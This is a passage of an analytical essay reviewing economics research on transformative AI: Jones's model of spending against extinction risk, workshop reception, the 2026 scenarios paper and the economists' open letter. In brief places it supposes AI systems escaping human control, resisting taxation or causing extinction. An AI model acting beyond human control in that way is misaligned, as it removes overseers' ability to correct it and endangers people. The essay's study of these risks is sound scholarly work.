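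Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds the move to consumption taxes less radical than they do, since most rich countries already have them. He worries more about displaced workers, and would rather subsidize meaningful work than rely on the universal payments in their model. He also asks why AI systems beyond human control would let anyone tax them. This seems to me the weak point of Stage 2, which assumes that AI systems independent enough to spend the economy's output on their own goals would still submit to taxation.

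### How much to spend on preventing extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) considers AI that is much better than people at most tasks and could kill everyone, either by itself or by helping someone make a deadly virus. These abilities enter his calculation only through the probability of extinction. He assumes that companies will build such AI. The Covid-19 pandemic encouraged him to treat the question as ordinary economics, because Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

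His starting point is the value of a statistical life, which measures how much money people will give up to avoid a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use a value of about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, gives the formula behind it:

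value of a statistical life = u / u′

Here u is the well-being a person would lose by dying, and u′ is the well-being they get from one more dollar. Willingness to pay to avoid a small risk is then the size of the risk times this value. For a 1 percent risk,

1% × $10 million = $100,000

This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. The figure doesn't depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

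But the $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and money might not achieve that. Jones's baseline has a 1 percent risk of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years of GDP spent)

He values the rest of an average person's life, ten years from now, at about 122 times a year's consumption. If x is the share of GDP spent on safety each year, the best x is where the benefit of another dollar equals its cost:

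6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1/2)^(10x) = 1 / (1 − x)²

On the left, 0.005 is the removable risk and 6.93 (ten times the natural logarithm of 2) is how fast spending reduces it. The right side rises with x because giving up a dollar hurts more when people have less left to live on. At x = 0, the benefit on the left is 4.2 and the cost on the right is 1, so some spending is worthwhile. The two sides are equal, at about 1.41, when x is 0.158, which is Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP. Spending that much would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

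He then changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption (baseline) | Lower value | Best spending, % of GDP | Higher value | Best spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9 | 80% | 20.8 |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes (50%) | 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3 | $15 million | 20.2 |
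| Years until the risk arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9 | 20 | 10.2 |

The best amount to spend depends most on the size of the risk and the share of it that spending can remove. As spending becomes more effective, the best amount first rises, then falls because reducing the risk costs less. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the best amount to 29.5 percent.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying most of the other numbers just as widely. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. He therefore concludes that spending more than 1 percent of GDP is probably justified.

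However, the equation has a problem with its units. The 6.93 includes a factor of ten because people spend on safety for ten years, but the equation counts the consumption they give up for only one of those years. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

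Counting all ten years of cost reduces the benefit of the first dollar from $4.20 to 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is nothing in the baseline and would be nothing in most of the simulations. The corrected equation gives Jones's 16 percent of GDP only if the risk is 10 percent, and about 8 percent of GDP if the risk is 5 percent. Risks of 10 and 5 percent are the median answers, depending on the question, in a survey of AI researchers that he cites. He can therefore still argue for very large spending, but only by using the researchers' estimates instead of the 1 percent he chose to be conservative.

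Smaller sums are easier to defend. In his workshop slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points. That is about two and a half times the reduction implied by the baseline formula, but the first projects in a neglected field could easily be that much more effective than average. However, nobody has measured how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, whereas estimates of the value of a life are at least based on choices people make.

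Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that governments value avoiding extinction as highly as Jones does. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defense reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest. At $750,000 per life, the $100 billion would have to lower AI risk by about 0.04 percentage points to be worth spending.

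Countries may spend little on preventing asteroid impacts even if their people care about extinction. Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries have an incentive to let others pay, since a deflected asteroid spares everyone. The incentives could be worse with AI, because other countries might speed up their development if the United States slowed its own for safety.

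Slowing AI also doesn't fit easily into a model where people buy safety. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself, and Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that drastically slowing AI is the only method now known. In that case, the main loss would be the benefits of AI that people gave up or had to wait for, which Jones's calculation leaves out.

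## Whether the workshop brought economists into the subject

Tom Cunningham, who took part in the workshop, estimated that about half of the papers in effect discussed AI that already existed. Participants gave four reasons for avoiding the premise of transformative AI, including fear of seeming credulous to colleagues. Cunningham also noticed that participants neither seriously disputed Charles Jones's argument for spending heavily to prevent extinction nor showed any urgency about it.

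### How many authors accepted the premise

The assumptions in the sixteen published chapters support his estimate, though only just.

| What the authors assume | Chapters |
|---|---|
| AI that matches the best human minds, or does most or all human work | Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb; Benjamin Jones (as one case among many); Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs; Restrepo; Stevenson; Brynjolfsson and Hitzig; Korinek and Lockwood; Charles Jones |
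| AI that replaces workers or does business on its own, but need not be a genius | Athey and Scott Morton; Hadfield and Koh; Shahidi and co-authors |
| AI not far from what existed in 2025 | Coyle and Poquiz; Manning and Aguirre; Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet; Ludwig and co-authors; Mullainathan and Rambachan |

The last two rows contain eight chapters, or half the total, and the last row alone contains five. A few chapters could be classified differently. Hadfield and Koh's perfectly coordinated agents, for instance, are well beyond anything available in 2025. But the organizers co-wrote three of the eight chapters in the first row. Of the thirteen chapters they did not co-write, only five accept the premise.

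The lack of urgency about extinction is harder to interpret. The workshop's rules let people accept a conclusion without believing the premise, but this is a weak excuse in Jones's case because his argument works with small probabilities. Someone who gives this kind of AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving, and a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone if it does, already accepts his baseline risk of 1 percent. The silence doesn't show that the argument was sound either, since his baseline leaves out nine of the ten years of spending.

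### The case for studying existing AI

Authors who stayed close to existing AI had better reasons for doing so than concern for their reputations. Only existing AI produces data, and researchers can use new data to correct a claim about it within a year or two. In August 2026, for example, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of AI and employment. With more data, the researchers found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap they associate with AI for young workers had widened to 19 percent.

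Measurements like these are also the starting point for models of much more powerful AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect tasks making up 14 percent of work, based on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. They assume that people actually used AI for a tenth of those tasks, partly because 18 percent of American firms reported using it in late 2025. Multiplying the two gives the share of all work done with AI:

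0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4%

Korinek and colleagues point out that the weak effects measured so far are consistent both with AI staying economically minor and with the very beginning of an upheaval. In their model, the possible futures hardly differ until after 2027. Economists can therefore learn little about which future is coming from a single study of existing AI, but they might learn a good deal by repeating it every six months.

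The objections economists raised in 2025 about what AI systems could not yet do have aged badly because the systems have improved so quickly, but their objections about cost and adoption have held up better. Thompson and colleagues warned that firms might keep hiring people long after they could in principle automate the work, and a figure of 1.4 percent is consistent with that. Korinek himself told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that in the big macroeconomic picture "you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

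### Becker's call to economists

In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker has much less patience with research on what he calls yesterday's AI. Becker left a junior research job in economics and now works with Cunningham at METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. The essay appeared after Cunningham joined METR and no later than May 2026. It opens with Becker's arrival at Heathrow in March 2020, when his family laughed at him for wearing a mask and gloves. He writes that talking to economists about AI feels much the same.

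Becker borrows his main argument from Cunningham, who thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will be better than people at nearly all non-physical work within a decade. Cunningham argues that no society has faced a shock like that, so economists should treat it as urgently as they would a world war or Covid. Becker doubts that many economists would reject this argument if they thought it through, and he knows tenured professors at leading departments who agree with it in private.

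He wants economists to work on three questions:

- how long it will be before AI can sharply speed up AI research
- whether, and how soon after that, something like superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would follow
- what governments should do, given the answers

The workshop largely passed over the first two questions. It set aside the question of timing as part of its premise, and no chapter is mainly about AI improving itself. Benjamin Jones's analysis of bottlenecks could help with the second, because AI research also has steps that are hard to speed up, such as waiting for a large training run to finish.

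Becker thinks that jobs and the spread of AI matter mainly insofar as they affect the enormous productive capacity that a few AI companies might soon control. A careful study of chatbots in call centers would tell him little about that capacity, even if it came out the next day, so his complaint differs from the common one that studies of AI are out of date by the time a journal prints them.

Yet much of the research he proposes is on existing AI. He wants randomized trials of AI in real technical work, surveys that follow technical workers' productivity over time, and contests in which people and AI attempt the same open-ended tasks and experts judge the results. Unlike the call-center study, these would help show how much AI is speeding up AI research. Choosing projects for that purpose is a good approach for someone who expects self-improving AI to drive most of what follows, but a poor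 one for someone mainly worried about Manning and Aguirre's clerical workers, who could lose their jobs to AI that never improves itself.

Becker argues that economists should accept being thought cranks, because the possible benefits are large and their colleagues' own view will soon be untenable. He also hopes for a "preference cascade", in which people who privately agree begin to say so, and each one makes it easier for the next. This is more persuasive for a tenured professor than for a doctoral student, because a student who goes on the job market in two years needs the hiring committee to have changed its mind by then.

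The essay itself got little visible response from economists. In the comments, one reader asks for more structural theories of how AI will affect business and science, and an AI system agrees with Becker at length.

### Reviews and citations

No review of the volume seems to have appeared by early December 2026, three months after publication, but academic journals often take a year or more to review a book. Individual chapters have had some attention. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast, Benzell and Fradkin discuss Restrepo's paper. They compare AI's relation to people with people's relation to ants, and suggest that even a vastly superior AI has limited time and might gain from leaving some work to people. Fradkin is not an outsider, however, since he co-wrote the volume's chapter on AI agents and market design.

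Citation counts were also low between January and July 2026:

| Work | Citations | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | 3 | April 2026 |
| The volume's introduction | 2 | July 2026 |
| Charles Jones's chapter | 2 | June 2026 |
| Restrepo's chapter | 1 | January 2026 |

These counts are a poor measure of how many economists have read the work, because they come from a database of economics papers that can be slow to pick up new citations and that lists the chapters separately from their working-paper versions. The citing papers are more informative. Of the three that cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, one is Korinek and Lockwood's workshop chapter, and the other two are about American job advertisements and Belgian AI start-ups. The two that cite Agrawal and colleagues are about jobs in finance and whether language models can be trusted in economic forecasting. All four outside papers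 appear to be about existing AI, so their authors cited work from the workshop without adopting its premise.

### The 2026 scenarios

The scenarios paper is the most substantial work from the same circle since the workshop. Korinek and Charles Jones wrote it with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, and the Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026. The authors thank Benjamin Jones, Restrepo and Hitzig, who all wrote chapters of the volume. They also thank Lashkari, who was a discussant, and Cunningham.

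They project the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them. "Cognitive occupations" are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
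| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A simple formula comes close to the model's results for productivity:

rise in productivity ≈ labor share × share of work done with AI × gain on that work

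In the substantial scenario the gain is 0.45 in logarithms, or 57 percent. The formula gives 0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent, compared with 3.1 percent in the full model. GDP rises by more than that because higher productivity also attracts investment.

Office workers fare worse in the extreme scenario for reasons besides the amount of AI. AI does 90 percent of its work without a person, compared with 75 percent in the substantial scenario, and creates no new tasks for people. Many displaced workers then look for jobs in other occupations at the same time. Workers get 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), so total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

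Even this result depends on how readily the economy can add machines and data centers. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but 9.2 percent lower if the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns.

None of the three scenarios goes as far as the workshop's premise. Even in the extreme one, AI does only about half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The scenarios also leave out robots, catastrophic risks (the subject of Jones's own chapter) and most of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Korinek discusses self-improvement elsewhere, and told Cole that fully automating AI research might set off explosive growth within as little as three years. The scenarios do combine the two kinds of work that divided the workshop, because they start from measurements of existing AI and show what would have to change for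 it to become transformative.

### The open letter

On 13 July 2026, the three organizers and Cunningham released a four-sentence open letter. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), reports more than 200 signatures from economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios (2026) put the number of signatories at nearly 2,000. The signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build institutions to steer it.

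This looks like the cascade that Becker wanted, and it should make the subject less embarrassing. A doctoral student can now point to Paul Krugman, Ben Bernanke and Tyler Cowen. But the letter's claims about what AI will do use "may" and "could", so someone who gave such a transformation a 5 percent chance could honestly sign it. Daron Acemoglu signed, although his published estimate of AI's effect on GDP is slightly lower than the modest scenario. He wrote on X that the pursuit of AGI was in effect an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and that AI needed redirecting. He could support the letter for that reason without expecting a country of geniuses.

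The critics mostly objected to the call for action. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) asked exactly what the actions were. Mordecai Kurz of Stanford did sign, but in *AI's economic reckoning* he called the statement too weak because it set out no principle for governments to follow. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution had the opposite worry, that policymakers would act before they knew what they were doing. He wrote that he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Cochrane raises a serious objection to regulation, but it gives economists no reason to avoid the research and, if anything, makes the research more useful.

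There is little sign that the profession had changed its forecasts. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, taken about a month before the letter. Eight expected AI to have no net effect on the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three expected a net gain. The sample was small, and the question was not about transformative AI. An economist could also expect the total number of jobs to stay the same while millions of people changed occupation.

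### What the workshop caused

Most of the people behind this later work were studying AI before September 2025. Korinek began studying it in 2015 and warned his future colleagues at the University of Virginia about the change before they hired him. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when the risk of extinction would justify stopping AI development. He had a draft of his workshop paper by January 2025 and presented it at an NBER meeting on growth that July. The workshop gave him discussants and a place to publish work he had already begun.

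Lockwood and Stevenson are better candidates for economists the workshop drew in. Lockwood's usual work, on public finance, was some way from AI. In December 2025 he and Korinek contributed an essay on government finances to the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, and Stevenson contributed one on meaning and social cohesion, according to Project Liberty Institute's announcement. But both essays are close to Lockwood's and Stevenson's workshop chapters, and Brynjolfsson's lab published the volume. Stronger evidence would be a paper on transformative AI by someone new to the subject, with no workshop organizer as co-author or editor. The best-known work of 2026 includes no clear example.

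The workshop may have had more effect on the organizers' own network. Two of its authors wrote the scenarios paper with colleagues at Anthropic, five other participants commented on it, and the three organizers ran the letter with Cunningham. Korinek and Jones might well have worked together anyway, but spending two days together at the workshop may have helped.

### Ties to AI companies

Korinek joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), and now heads its research on transformative AI while on leave from his university. He was therefore working for an AI company when he helped organize the letter and when the volume came out. The letter's signatories included executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

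Agrawal has disclosed to the NBER that he owns shares in several technology companies. He sits on two boards, those of the business-services company Genpact and the robot maker Sanctuary. Brynjolfsson has disclosed that he was paid for some of the more than 400 talks he has given.

An AI company gains if investors and governments believe that AI will transform the economy, so readers should be careful with work it pays for. The scenarios paper is at least easy to check. It lists every assumption, includes a scenario in which AI hardly matters, and comes with an online tool that lets anyone change the numbers. The dependence on company data is harder to avoid, since two of the model's inputs come from records of how people use Claude, which outsiders cannot collect. Becker suggests that economists work out which data from AI companies would be most informative, which might put them in a better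 position to ask for it.

### Routes for people who were not invited

Economists who were not invited to the workshop can start with a Stanford course, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, held over two weeks in August 2025, a month before the workshop. It had 48 students, 32 of whom were doing economics doctorates or about to start them. Phil Trammell, a postdoctoral researcher at Brynjolfsson's lab, gave most of the lectures, and the guests included Brynjolfsson and Charles Jones. The lectures began with standard models of automation and growth and went on to bottlenecks in research, AI safety and existential risk.

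The course did not run in 2026, but the slides and most of the recordings are free online, along with exercises for some lectures. An economist could work through them privately and without anyone's permission. Students in 2025 wanted more on how the current effects of AI connect to models of advanced AI, and a session on AI itself to match the opening review of economics. Anyone using the materials alone would need to fill the same gaps, and the scenarios paper is a good place to start on connecting current effects to the models.

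Korinek is faculty co-director of the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at the University of Virginia. The initiative runs scenario-planning workshops in which staff and students from every field consider what rapid progress in AI would mean for their own subject. Economists did something similar at the NBER workshop, but EconTAI's participants don't need an established reputation or a finished paper. Its workshops are for people at the university, so they are of little use to economists elsewhere.

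Economists can also enter the subject through research organizations such as METR, without depending on academic hiring committees. Becker describes METR as so overstretched that some of the most basic questions go unanswered, and thinks economists could make important contributions quickly because the field is still shallow. Their training in designing trials and surveys is useful there. Taking such a job usually means leaving academic economics, as Cunningham and Becker both did, and it may be hard to go back. Someone who wants to stay in academia could run one of Becker's proposed trials from a university. Colleagues would regard a well-designed experiment on programmers' productivity as ordinary applied economics, even if they think superintelligence is science fiction.
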